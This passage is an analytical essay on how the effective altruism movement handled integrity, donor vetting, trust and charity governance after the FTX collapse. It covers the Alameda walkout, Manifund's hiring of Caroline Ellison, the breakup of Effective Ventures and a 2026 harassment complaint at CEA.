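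Condemning the fraud conditionally made sense, because nobody outside FTX yet knew exactly what had happened. But condemning fraud is easy for a charity or a philosopher, and hardly anyone in the movement had defended it. MacAskill claimed that effective altruists had emphasized integrity for years, which was true of their published work. He went further when he admitted that he had probably been wrong to regard worries about people misusing the movement's ideas as speculative and unlikely. Several people who replied were more interested in his dealings with Bankman-Fried than in his principles.

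### How the guidance changed

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours sent subscribers to its career-advice newsletter *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022). The fourth value, a "collaborative spirit", called for high standards of honesty. The author described effective altruism as "cultivating a good character while ambitiously working towards a better world." He explained that he had written the newsletter before FTX collapsed and had taken the values from an introduction he wrote the previous summer, so it was not a response to FTX. 80,000 Hours broke with its past much more clearly by withdrawing its praise of Bankman-Fried than by anything it said about character.

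That introduction was for effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main website. One early version, also titled *What is effective altruism?*, mentioned integrity under the same fourth value. It called for "high standards of honesty, integrity, and compassion" and rejected the view that the ends justify the means. As of November 2026, the site has a revised introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, with a different set of four principles:

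- scope sensitivity, which means caring about how many people an action helps
- impartiality
- a "scout mindset", or a willingness to find out that one is wrong
- recognition of tradeoffs

Integrity isn't on the list, but the sentences about honesty and about ends and means come shortly after the list. They have barely changed, except that a "good citizen" is now a "good global citizen" who works "ambitiously" toward a better world.

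The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) *Core EA principles* lists the same four principles. It puts consequentialism on a longer, more tentative list, and adds that effective altruists care about more than outcomes and want to avoid reasoning that the ends justify the means. These lists matter somewhat more now that CEA presents the movement mainly through its principles. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, CEA's new chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote that the movement's value lies in asking how best to help others, and in the tools and principles for answering that question.

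Integrity was one of the movement's five main principles before its largest scandal, but it isn't one of its four main principles today. A fairly innocent explanation is that the newer lists are meant to show what distinguishes effective altruists from other people who want to do good. Hardly any charity would say it was against honesty, but many would object to treating a stranger abroad the same as a neighbor. In 2018, *Definition of EA* separated integrity from the movement's defining ideas for much the same reason. *Starting the EA Values Project* still lists the older guiding principles as current, alongside the newer ones.

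The collapse changed the written guidance on integrity surprisingly little. The warning against harmful careers, the appeal to character and the commitment to honesty all came before it. Repeating them may still have been useful, since new members arrive every year and most have never read an essay from 2008. But if the right guidance already existed in 2021 and didn't help, the movement probably needed something other than better guidance.

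### When the stakes look large enough

The hardest objection to all of these arguments is that a rule justified by its consequences should be broken whenever breaking it would have better consequences. The false claim that raised $1 million only broke even, but if it had raised $100 million with the same risk of exposure, the expected gain would have been a hundred times the expected loss. A lie that slightly reduced the risk of human extinction might seem even easier to justify. The rule would then be weakest in the causes that many effective altruists consider most important.

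In a familiar case, a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use her organs to save two others. Utilitarians usually answer that people would stop trusting hospitals, and that only a naive consequentialist would overlook this. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche*, a post from October 2025, treats that answer as a stock defense. Readers voted the post down, but it raises the fair worry that the usual answer depends on somebody finding out.

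Yudkowsky would say that a person who thinks she has found such a case is probably mistaken, because the bias that makes her want to break the rule also affects her estimates of the stakes and the risk of discovery. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the invented example about charitable frauds, someone who approved of a fraud was right only 4 percent of the time, yet she should still have gone ahead if the good frauds did more than 22 times as much good as the bad ones did harm. The rule would have no exceptions only if her judgment got worse at least as fast as the stakes grew. That may well happen, since people easily exaggerate the importance of their own projects, but nobody has measured it.

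Yudkowsky didn't claim to have solved the problem. He considered telling philosophers that no human could be certain enough to kill one person to save five, but thought this would be a dodge. He noted that every legal system implicitly accepts that punishing the guilty will mean sending some innocent people to prison.

Christiano's argument holds up better, because people often need to trust someone most when the stakes are high. In a reply to a critic, he mentioned the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a driver who finds a man stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. She is good at reading people, so she will leave him there if he is the sort of man who would reconsider paying once he was safe. He does better by being someone who keeps his word, even though he gains nothing from paying once he reaches town.

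FTX's customers were in a similar position to the driver. If they had known that Bankman-Fried would use their deposits whenever the cause seemed good enough, most would have kept their money elsewhere, however large his fortune or good his cause. But they couldn't judge his intentions as well as the driver can judge her passenger's, and a passenger who lies well enough can get to town without paying. One of Christiano's critics argued similarly that a true utilitarian should consider how people actually respond to him rather than how they would respond if they knew everything.

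Urgency weakens the argument further. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt accepted that a good reputation matters less to someone who thinks the next few years are decisive, since many of its benefits take a long time to arrive. They added that a good reputation is still beneficial, but a person who expects a catastrophe soon might easily decide that she has to do without it.

A consequentialist could also try to become someone who values honesty for its own sake. The philosopher Chappell distinguishes attitudes that are correct according to a moral theory from attitudes that would be best to have. A strict utilitarian thinks only welfare is worth wanting for its own sake, but if people do more good when they also hate lying, she has reason to become someone who hates lying. This could work for people whose habits guide them more than their theories do, but it is less reassuring in someone who keeps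 checking whether the theory still requires her to be honest.

A person can also accept side constraints that don't depend on consequences. MacAskill does, and Christiano seems to have moved some way in that direction. This avoids the objection by giving up the idea that only consequences matter, which a committed utilitarian won't want to do. Ord's point that she might be wrong about utilitarianism still gives her some reason to keep her word when she calculates that breaking it would do more good, though a large enough expected benefit could outweigh that reason.

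The objection is therefore right in theory, because someone who cares only about consequences can't rule out lying when the stakes are high enough. But it is much less useful to a real person considering an exception, who can't be sure about the stakes, whether her actions will stay secret, or her own motives. Before acting, she could describe her plan to the people who would bear the loss, or to someone with nothing to gain from it. Bankman-Fried could have asked FTX's customers whether Alameda could borrow their deposits, and most of them would probably have refused.

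## Trust: judging donors and colleagues

Vouching for someone goes further than taking his money or working with him, because it tells other people that they can rely on him, and they may be harmed if they do. Leading effective altruists vouched for Bankman-Fried even though several of them had reportedly heard serious complaints about him years earlier.

Ord's point that people can turn someone away on much weaker evidence than a court requires applies to recommendations too. A court has to establish that someone committed a particular crime, while a former colleague asked for a reference only has to predict how the person will behave. A string of small lies may be reason enough to withhold a recommendation.

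Suppose a recommendation does $1 million of good if the person is honest and $9 million of harm if he isn't. Giving it does more harm than good on average once the chance that he is dishonest passes 10 percent, because 0.1 × $9 million equals 0.9 × $1 million. A jury that convicted people on a 10 percent chance of guilt would imprison nine innocent people for every guilty one. But many honest people have an angry former colleague, and a movement that shut them all out would soon be short of people.

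### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of CEA. Almost everyone who joined at first was an effective altruist, as were the two donors who provided the early money. Within months the firm's other managers had turned against him. In April 2018 they confronted him, offered to buy him out if he resigned, and threatened to quit if he didn't. He refused the next day. Four managers left, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

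TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, drew on interviews with seven people and on a document the managers had prepared for the meeting. In it, they accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had.

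Another former employee, who had left their own company to join Alameda and quit after about three months, replied in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The author agreed that the accounting was poor and thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who played video games when he should have been talking to his staff. Other parts of the story didn't match the author's experience. One of TIME's unnamed sources recalled Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy a critic, but Bankman-Fried had let the author tell job candidates why they shouldn't join. Early executives believed he had agreed to keep 40 percent of the firm and then registered himself as its sole owner. The author was at least 80 percent confident that the truth was more complicated, and had been paid fairly for shares that nobody had yet put in writing.

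The walkout and the bad accounting are well supported, since people who disagree about Bankman-Fried agree on both. The threat and the broken promise about ownership are disputed. The claim that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates comes from three former employees whom TIME didn't name.

### Who heard the complaints

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in 2018, according to four people who knew of the conversations. TIME also reviewed emails and reported that at least three people had personally cautioned MacAskill by the end of 2019.

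It is less clear what the three men did about it. Some of TIME's sources said that leaders played the complaints down as normal startup squabbles or as one person's word against another's. One senior effective altruist wrote in an email to others that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor." Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay's who was with her when she spoke to MacAskill by phone in late 2018, said that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened Tara." TIME doesn't report what the threat was.

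The complaints may have had some effect. By the end of 2018 leaders were debating whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board, and he left it in 2019. One person told TIME that CEA had also investigated its dealings with Alameda that year, and that MacAskill had done part of the work. CEA didn't tell TIME why Bankman-Fried left. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because EV's outside investigation was still under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond, so TIME's account lacks their side.

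None of the people who complained claims to have warned anyone about a specific crime. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so nobody could have discovered it at the time of the walkout. The leaders had evidence only about character, which raises the question of how much it should have influenced them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 founder in 100 is seriously dishonest, and that a credible colleague accuses half of the dishonest founders of lying, but also a tenth of the honest ones. The chance that a founder is dishonest is then about 5 percent after one complaint, 20 percent after two independent complaints, and 56 percent after three. If the limit for vouching is 10 percent, as in the earlier example, one complaint isn't enough reason to stop vouching for a founder, but two are. The complaints about Bankman-Fried weren't independent, because they came from a single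 quarrel, and someone might fairly have counted them as not much more than one. But people who give up their jobs over a complaint are probably sincere.

The leaders are easier to criticize for what they said later. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill texted him, offering to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became public in a lawsuit. MacAskill could have made the introduction and also mentioned that some of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues had left on bad terms, so Musk could ask them why.

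In less than nine months, the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes, including about $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill. One person who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. His wealth can't be the whole explanation, because in 2018 he was running a troubled startup and had no such fortune. More plausibly, his money later made people reluctant to reopen a question they thought they had settled. An early Alameda employee also said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill had discouraged people who hoped to work in the movement from speaking up.

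### Checking donors at Effective Ventures

EV had a policy on checking donors before the collapse, but Zachary Robinson, who took over its US charity in January 2023, couldn't tell how much effort anyone had put into it. Under the stricter process that followed, EV checked the background of everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to EV or one of its projects. That threshold was less than 0.1 percent of what the two EV charities received in 2023.

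EV staff screened donors with LSEG World-Check One, a commercial tool that relies mainly on legal investigations and existing reports of misbehavior. They also gave more weight than before to what they had heard about a donor's character. EV could now turn down money from someone who had never been accused of a crime. It kept an internal list of people whose money it wouldn't take, which projects used when deciding whom to approach.

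The process had a modest effect. At least one project decided not to ask a particular person for money, but Robinson said in 2024 that EV had never returned a donation because of these checks. Not every fundraiser knew who was on the list, so a project could in theory spend months courting someone whom EV would then refuse.

Robinson thought these checks would probably not have caught the fraud at FTX. The screening tool can only flag people whom the authorities or the press have already caught, and in early 2022 most of the press admired Bankman-Fried. Robinson said that finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit. Even that might not have been enough, since FTX had audited accounts and had passed major investors' checks. A reader of *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* pointed out that nobody had asked the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls. A charity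 can hardly demand a better audit from a company that wants to give it money.

The greater weight on character might have done more, since complaints about Alameda were already circulating. But two of the people who had reportedly heard them, MacAskill and Beckstead, were EV trustees at the time of the collapse. A rule requiring EV to consider a donor's character would have helped only if someone less attached to Bankman-Fried had applied it. Refusing his money would have spared EV a legal claim but would not have protected FTX's customers. A public endorsement could harm customers more than a quiet donation, and EV's process covered only donations.

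### Warning signs that people can hide

Any check for warning signs also gives people a reason to hide them. Yudkowsky made this argument on the EA Forum after the collapse, in a dispute over Bankman-Fried's romantic relationship with Ellison, the head of Alameda. Some people thought investors and donors should have asked whether the two were a couple.

A commenter who worked in financial risk management considered the question routine. Romantic partners may take risks for each other that business partners wouldn't, or help each other to avoid embarrassment, and they can often get each other's passwords. Yudkowsky answered that if a truthful "yes" loses someone an investment, some people will say "no." He argued that a rule against visible signs of misconduct first leads people to hide the signs, and reduces misconduct only if the signs are strong and hard to hide.

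Yudkowsky and the commenter agreed on more than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky said that the research institute he founded would certainly want to know if two employees responsible for checking the same accounts fell in love. He said it would move one of them to other work and try to do so without penalty or fuss, so that nobody had a reason to keep quiet. The commenter said this was standard practice. They still disagreed about whether outsiders such as investors should know. Disclosure works best when it does little harm to the person disclosing, which is possible when the remedy is a change of duties but much harder when the remedy is losing the deal.

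EV's checks can't avoid this difficulty, because they are meant to refuse some people. A donor who learns that charities listen to his former employees could treat his employees better, or he could pay them to sign agreements not to criticize him. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* says that its writer signed no such agreement on leaving Alameda and had heard that none of the others had either, but the next founder might take care to get them signed.

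That author thought it was "fragile" to rely on people noticing warning signs, and preferred checks that run by default. For example, a charity can require two people to approve every large payment. Such a rule is harder to game because it doesn't depend on how trustworthy somebody seems, and it isn't insulting because it applies to everyone. But a charity can impose it only on its own staff, and still has to judge its donors and the people it hires.

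### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

Manifund is an online platform where donors fund AI safety and other EA projects. Its founder, Austin Chen, also co-founded Manifold, a prediction market. Manifund gets most of its income from a 5 percent fee for matching donors with projects. In the fall of 2026 it held an estimated $6 million to $8 million, most of it assigned to donors' accounts or particular projects, so its users have to trust it with their money.

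On 11 September, Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that "Carol", who had answered users' questions and published posts at Manifund all summer, was Caroline Ellison. She started a work trial on 13 July, about six months after leaving prison, and became a full-time employee on 10 August. Her job is to develop the funding platform and study how donors can direct their money well.

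Ellison's case is clearer than Bankman-Fried's was in 2018. Nobody doubts what she did, so people disagree only about when to trust her again, and with what.

Chen's main argument was redemption. Ellison had admitted her faults, helped return money to FTX's creditors and served her sentence, and he wanted to give her a chance to contribute. He also argued that the work was urgent and that Manifund was short of capable people. She knew about finance, and had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded five- to six-figure transactions. He described her as kind, humble and hardworking, and asked donors to judge Manifund by its results. They could inspect its finances, its source code and her changes to it.

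Chen was also open about his personal reasons for hiring Ellison. He had liked her blog and had invited her to a festival he was running because he wanted to meet her. He felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had provided seed money for Manifold and paid for the conference where he met his wife. One reader, posting as Electrace, objected that most of these were not business reasons to hire her, and that finding bad transactions was the least one should expect of anyone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Chen had advertised the position or considered other candidates.

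The reconciliation tool is good evidence that Ellison is competent, but few people had doubted that. By her own account, she had followed Bankman-Fried's orders at Alameda, so a donor would want to know who at Manifund can move money and who checks them. Chen wrote that he and Ellison would be "extremely motivated" not to repeat FTX's mistakes. That is surely true, but donors would again be relying on motives.

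The pseudonym is harder to defend. Chen called it a "minor deception" and apologized, but said he would do it again because people often work with someone famous who uses another name. Ellison said she hadn't wanted a public announcement when Manifund might let her go a month later. Her reason covers the four-week trial but not the month after it. By Christiano's test of integrity, Chen should have asked how users would have behaved if they had known who Carol was. Chen expected some of them to be "skittish" once they found out. He later said that his pledge to give Ellison money in connection with her blogging was partly a joke and partly misdirection, and that he had never meant her to take it.

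### Whether she had earned it

That same day, Cate Hall commented that Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other EA organizations as well as Manifund. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, noted that the timing was awkward because the FTX estate was suing Manifund over money Manifund had received before FTX collapsed.

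Robinson, replying as chief executive of CEA, said he believed in second chances and had briefly managed a large funder's program on criminal justice reform. But he thought people had to earn trust, especially from a community they had harmed, and that Ellison had gone from prison for financial crimes to influence over finances and philanthropy much too fast. He wrote that CEA would not give a finance job to anyone recently convicted of financial fraud, whatever the effect on its reputation. He had seen EA institutions lose tens of millions of dollars and years of work in the crisis, and concluded that the movement had trusted people "too easily and too fast."

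He also held Ellison's decision to take the job against her. He argued that she should have known it would hurt other people, so he doubted that she was on her way to earning trust back. This seems a little harsh, since she needed work and had an offer, though she could have looked for work outside philanthropy. She wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and completely understood why people might not want to work with her.

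Chen and Robinson relied on different norms, but each accepted the other's in part. Chen appealed to mercy and to the idea that people should judge a colleague by her present work. Robinson appealed to the duty of anyone who looks after other people's money, and to the right of those who were harmed to decide when they are ready to trust again. Both norms can be sound if they apply to different jobs. Someone can deserve a second chance at writing software without yet deserving one near donors' accounts. Ellison's job falls between the two, since the software she works on tracks donors' money. Robinson didn't say how much time would be enough or what Ellison could do to show that she had changed. Without such a standard, a temporary exclusion can easily become permanent.

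They also disagreed about who should decide. Robinson called the hire a unilateral decision that used up trust belonging to the whole movement. Chen answered that Manifund was a minor organization, with two full-time staff and about $10 million in grants in a year, and that he hadn't expected anyone to take its hiring as representative of EA. But Ellison is one of the few people in this story whom the general public has heard of. Chen had some idea of the danger. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* recounts that he wrote on X that the hire "could blow up quite badly."

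CEA didn't try to overrule him, and Robinson acknowledged that it had no power to. It announced that it would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programs, such as recruiting booths at its conferences, "for the foreseeable future." This penalty is fairly mild and lets other donors and organizations decide for themselves. It was also a much more public response than the movement's leaders are known to have made to the complaints about Alameda. But this decision was much easier than turning away an admired billionaire on the word of his former colleagues, because Ellison had already pleaded guilty and CEA gave up little by distancing itself from a small platform.

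### After the announcement

In later comments on the forum, Austin Chen called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable," apologized for making its work harder, and said he hoped that he, Ellison and Manifund would someday regain its trust. But when a critic compared the hire to his earlier invitation to Richard Hanania, a controversial political writer, Chen said he felt "somewhat vindicated" about Hanania, who had since supported several EA causes.

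Protos reported that Chen was openly wondering whether the hire might force Manifund to close, but didn't quote him saying so. Chen estimated that Manifund had about $400,000 free to spend, enough for three to six months. He was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the estate's lawsuit, and was open to returning the disputed money if people would then accept Manifund's working with Ellison. He worried that most would keep away regardless, and set up a poll to find out.

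Ellison still appeared to be at Manifund in late November, when MEAWW described her work there in an article about *The Altruists*, a Netflix drama about FTX released on 19 November. Four days after the premiere, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an attack on the movement, opened with her photograph and a caption saying Manifund had hired her "against considerable uproar." Chen's critics had feared this kind of publicity, although the caption did mention that many people had objected.

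## Governance: boards, financial controls and the breakup of Effective Ventures

A charity's board is a small group, usually unpaid, who are legally responsible for it. In Britain they are called trustees. They hire and supervise the chief executive, approve the budget, and make sure the charity obeys the law and spends its money on its stated purpose. They don't run the charity from day to day, so they depend on the staff for information and need enough time to ask for it.

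A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lends its legal status to other people's projects. A small team that wants to run conferences can join a sponsor and start work within weeks, without registering a charity, recruiting trustees or hiring a bookkeeper. The sponsor receives the project's donations, employs its staff and signs its contracts.

The drawback is that anyone with a claim against one project has to sue the sponsor. Suppose a sponsor has 12 projects, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of provoking a serious lawsuit. Each project is then exposed to a 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, chance of at least one such lawsuit per year, compared with 2 percent on its own. Donors can limit the damage by legally restricting a gift to one purpose, which in some places protects the money from the sponsor's creditors if the sponsor's accounts are in order. But all the projects still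 share the legal bills, the distraction and the bad press.

### Effective Ventures in mid-2022

EV's operations team started as two people working for CEA, according to *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*. By 2022 it served about a dozen projects, which differed greatly in their work and risks and together spent tens of millions of dollars more than EV's systems could comfortably handle. Idealist's *Effective Ventures* lists nine of them, including the pledge organization Giving What We Can, the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy and the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

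Neither the UK nor the US charity had a chief executive, so two boards of volunteers made the big decisions. Robinson later wrote that EV's trustees gave it more time than most trustees give a charity, but had so many projects to oversee that each got too little. EV's one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, covered every project that operated in the UK, and the US charity had no equivalent. EV also had no rules for what would happen if one project ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed, but had carried out few of them.

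Some projects were also spending money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Suppose the foundation promises a project $1 million, and the project spends $400,000 from EV's general funds before any of the grant arrives. No one had agreed to give those general funds to the project, and if the foundation then fails, EV is $400,000 short. Robinson called spending promised money early an embarrassing mistake. Even a charity that doesn't suspect fraud has reason to wait for the money, since honest donors also go broke or change their minds.

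Beckstead's and MacAskill's posts at the FTX Foundation created a different problem, a conflict of interest. A trustee should worry if his charity depends too much on one donor, while the head of that donor's foundation wants charities to accept its grants. Someone who holds both positions may still decide well, but his colleagues can't be sure whose interests he is serving.

### New chief executives and new boards

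EV appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive of the UK charity in November 2022 and Robinson as interim chief executive of the US charity in January 2023. Rob Gledhill later succeeded Lempel. The boards wanted people who worked on EV full-time, could decide faster than a committee, and would feel personally responsible for the result. Robinson said the change reduced the main decision makers from seven to two. EV also hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff.

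The new arrangement also created a conflict of interest. In early 2024 Robinson became chief executive of CEA while remaining head of EV US, so he was running both a sponsor and one of its projects. He said he would have preferred different people in the two roles, but that a long search had not found a suitable replacement. He promised to disclose conflicts to the board and to recuse himself from decisions where necessary, such as those about CEA's departure from EV.

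By October 2024, everyone who had been on either EV board when FTX collapsed had left. Some left because they were exhausted or wanted to do other work, one left after an accusation of misconduct, and others left over disagreements with the movement's leaders, so the turnover was not a purge. MacAskill had meant to stay on the UK board until EV found new trustees, but the search took too long. He also had to recuse himself from every decision about FTX and many others that its collapse affected, which left him with little to do.

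EV also changed how it chose trustees, giving more weight to experience running organizations. It had previously looked for familiarity with effective altruism and fields like philosophy. Integrity became a much more explicit criterion. EV asked candidates to declare conflicts of interest and anything in their past that might cause controversy, and reviewed their social media. It consulted CEA's community health team and gave the heads of EV's projects a chance to object. It also took references from a person the candidate suggested and from former colleagues EV picked itself.

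The last check is probably the most useful, because any candidate can find one person to praise them. It might also have counted against Bankman-Fried, since several of his former colleagues thought he was a liar, but these checks apply to trustees and he was a donor. Many of the people EV consulted also belonged to the same movement as the candidates, so they might share its blind spots or hesitate to criticize someone influential.

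Board seats were hard to fill. Even after EV had chief executives, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. In 2024 the US board had four members and the UK board three, which Robinson thought was too few for a permanent organization. If one of three trustees has a conflict of interest and another resigns, only one is left to vote.

### Conflicts, budgets and complaints

EV already had a policy on conflicts of interest, but trustees rarely discussed it and had little encouragement to question one another. Under the new rules, trustees and chief executives had to report investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships that might affect their judgment. EV reminded them of this every year and asked about conflicts before each vote. Staff also had to report personal relationships that affected hiring, grants or management. The rules were meant to prevent biased decisions,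 as well as honest ones that others couldn't trust. Robinson worried slightly that trustees had become too strict and were leaving the room more often than necessary, which deprived EV of their advice.

The new financial rules specified when a project could spend money and required it to keep reserves, so that a project that lost its funding could close in an orderly way without leaving unpaid bills for other projects. For example, a project that spends $100,000 a month and needs four months to give its staff notice and end its contracts should begin closing while it still has $400,000. Reserves can't protect a charity against every loss, and one that could lose half its income without being affected would probably be hoarding donations. EV US also changed auditors and got better advice as a result, according to Robinson.

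EV's whistleblowing policy had existed for years, but some employees may not have known about it. The new version was easier to find and gave staff a choice of contacts, who included both a man and a woman and varied in how involved they were in the movement. Employees could also write anonymously to the boards. EV told staff that it couldn't promise complete confidentiality, because an investigation or the law might require it to identify the person who made a report.

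EV revised its misconduct policies after one of its UK trustees was accused of sexual misconduct. It added contacts, explained which complaints would go to senior managers, and set up an anonymous form. EV had three overlapping policies, on misconduct, grievances and harassment, and Robinson admitted that employees might still be unsure which one to use. The main reforms also included the donor checks described above.

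### The Charity Commission's inquiry

On 19 November 2022, EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later and published its findings in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) on 22 May 2024.

After the collapse, the trustees set aside the FTX money that EV UK still held, £3.3 million and a further $300,000. The National Crime Agency also granted them a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who suspect that money they have to handle may come from crime. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly, cooperated fully and tried to serve the charity's interests.

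The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had operated before FTX's collapse. EV UK had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, the month before the collapse, and had given nobody formal training on them. The Commission found it unclear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation at any given time, but it found no evidence that either had acted against EV's interests, or that EV had left a conflict over FTX's money unmanaged. EV UK had also failed to follow its own financial policies or to review them regularly as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

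The Commission also looked at how EV UK had handled the misconduct accusation, which concerned an incident before the man became a trustee. It found no pattern of similar incidents at the charity. It thought the revised safeguarding policies mostly followed its guidance but could be stronger, and in January 2024 it gave the trustees formal advice about them.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing." That fairly summarizes what the Commission said about the trustees' conduct, but not what it said about their preparation. The Charity Commission (2024) said EV was on "a surer footing for the future." Robinson said EV had made its reforms on its own initiative, and the Commission also reported that the trustees were already fixing the problems.

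The inquiry was narrow, however. The Commission regulates only the UK charity, which received about 16 percent of the money that EV later returned. The Commission examined whether trustees had met their legal duty, which is a lower standard than judging Bankman-Fried wisely.

### The settlements with FTX

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can demand back some of the money it gave away beforehand, so that creditors can share it. In November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a deal under which EV US would return more than $22.5 million (Cameron 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The next month, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that both EV charities had settled.

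EV UK and EV US together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all that they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to the Charity Commission, EV UK's share was $4,246,503.16, which leaves about $22.54 million for EV US. The estate gave up its claims to roughly $2.7 million that EV US had received in 2018 and 2019. Older gifts are often harder for an estate to recover, partly because it may have to show that the giver was already insolvent at the time.

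EV paid the settlement with money from FTX and money that another donor had knowingly allowed it to use for that purpose. Robinson could therefore assure people that new donations to EV's projects wouldn't go to FTX's creditors. This arrangement also means that other donors may have ended up paying for some of the work FTX had funded in 2022.

In January 2023, Effective Ventures (2023) said publicly that the UK charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations." Robinson wrote in 2024 that EV had been in a financial crisis, because it had counted on millions more from FTX and faced claims for what it had already received. Both statements may be accurate, since the first concerned only the UK charity, but it would have given donors little sign of the crisis Robinson described.

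### Breaking up

EV could have carried on with its new staff and rules, but in November 2023 its UK trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organization and sponsor no new ones, according to its accounts for the year to June 2024 (Effective Ventures, 2024). The US board made the same choice. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Gledhill said that the Charity Commission had not encouraged the breakup, and that EV had not decided on it because of anything it expected the Commission to do.

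The main reason for the breakup was that the projects shared risk. Giving What We Can handles other people's donations and needs their complete trust, while CEA's community health team deals with accusations between members, which can easily lead to legal threats. A rule cautious enough for one could stifle the other. This became obvious during the crisis, when EV restricted what all its staff could say about FTX, including staff whose projects had never dealt with it. EV was also a more attractive target for a lawsuit than any single project, because it held more money.

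Under *EV updates*, one reader asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Another replied that such companies usually own legally separate subsidiaries, so a claim against one doesn't normally extend to the others. EV's projects were not legally separate. EV could perhaps have separated them, but once each project had its own legal entity, board and managers, EV would have had little left to offer them.

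After separating, the 12 projects in the earlier example would provoke just as many lawsuits in total, but each would have to deal only with its own. Each would also have to pay for its own accountants, lawyers and insurance, which they used to share, and this would be hardest on the smallest projects. Robinson still thought the movement could use a fiscal sponsor, but he thought it would be easier to build a new one than to repair EV.

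EV expected the breakup to take one to two years, or until about the end of 2025. CEA announced its departure in January 2024, in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, and GovAI and Longview had left by October 2024. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced in May 2025 that it was independent, with a nonprofit company to run its programs and a charity to handle donations, each with its own board. EV UK was still a registered charity in May 2026, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a copy of the official register. EV therefore hadn't finished closing down by then, though a charity can remain registered long after its projects have left.

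Although the organizations have separated, some people still hold roles at more than one of them. *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists CEA's chief operating officer, who had also been an EV trustee, and an Open Philanthropy employee among the new board members. 80,000 Hours disclosed both jobs, and people who understand the work are useful on a board. But putting a funder's employee on the board of an organization that may want its money creates the same sort of tie that the Charity Commission had worried about at EV.

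One reader of *EV updates* proposed limiting each person to a leadership or board position at only one EA organization. Another liked the general idea but said it would take many people. He thought a small charity needed five board members, a medium-sized one seven to nine, and a large one nine to eleven. EV had struggled to fill seven seats, and by his estimate a movement with many separate charities would have several hundred to fill.

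The new boards had some advice to draw on. In 2023 Julia Wise, who worked on community health at CEA, studied possible reforms across EA organizations with Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald. Wise wrote a guide for boards in the movement. Robinson later recommended that boards read it along with ordinary advice for charities. The reform study had no power over any organization, and after the breakup EV couldn't impose rules on its former projects, though it let them copy its policies.

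### A complaint about CEA in 2026

A case at CEA seriously tested the misconduct reforms within about two years. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published on 27 February 2026, Fran (2026) described what had happened to her as an employee there. She had helped organize EA Global, the movement's main conferences.

By her account, a colleague sent a long document to CEA's HR department, the chief executive and three other people in November 2024. In it he described her rape, which had happened outside work and was unrelated to CEA. He also speculated about her mental health and discussed having asked her out twice. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to the document. Nobody officially told her about it, and CEA took no action to protect her for about nine months. She knew of it only because one recipient had told her privately and begged her not to let HR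 find out.

She filed a complaint in August 2025, and an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. CEA ordered them both not to have contact but let the man keep working in the same office and attend the events she organized. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

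CEA then began a process that led to the man's resignation. It also hired an experienced HR manager, apologized to Fran in writing and reached a financial settlement with her that left her free to speak. Fran was grateful, but couldn't tell whether CEA had acted because of the second investigation or because she had said she would publish her story.

Robinson apologized publicly as CEA's chief executive and said that people there, himself included, had harmed her through their actions and inaction. He explained that the man had written the document mainly to complain about a colleague's behavior. CEA's staff had focused on keeping the complaint confidential and not punishing him for it, and had failed to act on the rest of what he wrote. Robinson said that CEA should have investigated without waiting for her, that the law limited what else he could disclose, and that training alone wouldn't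 solve the problem.

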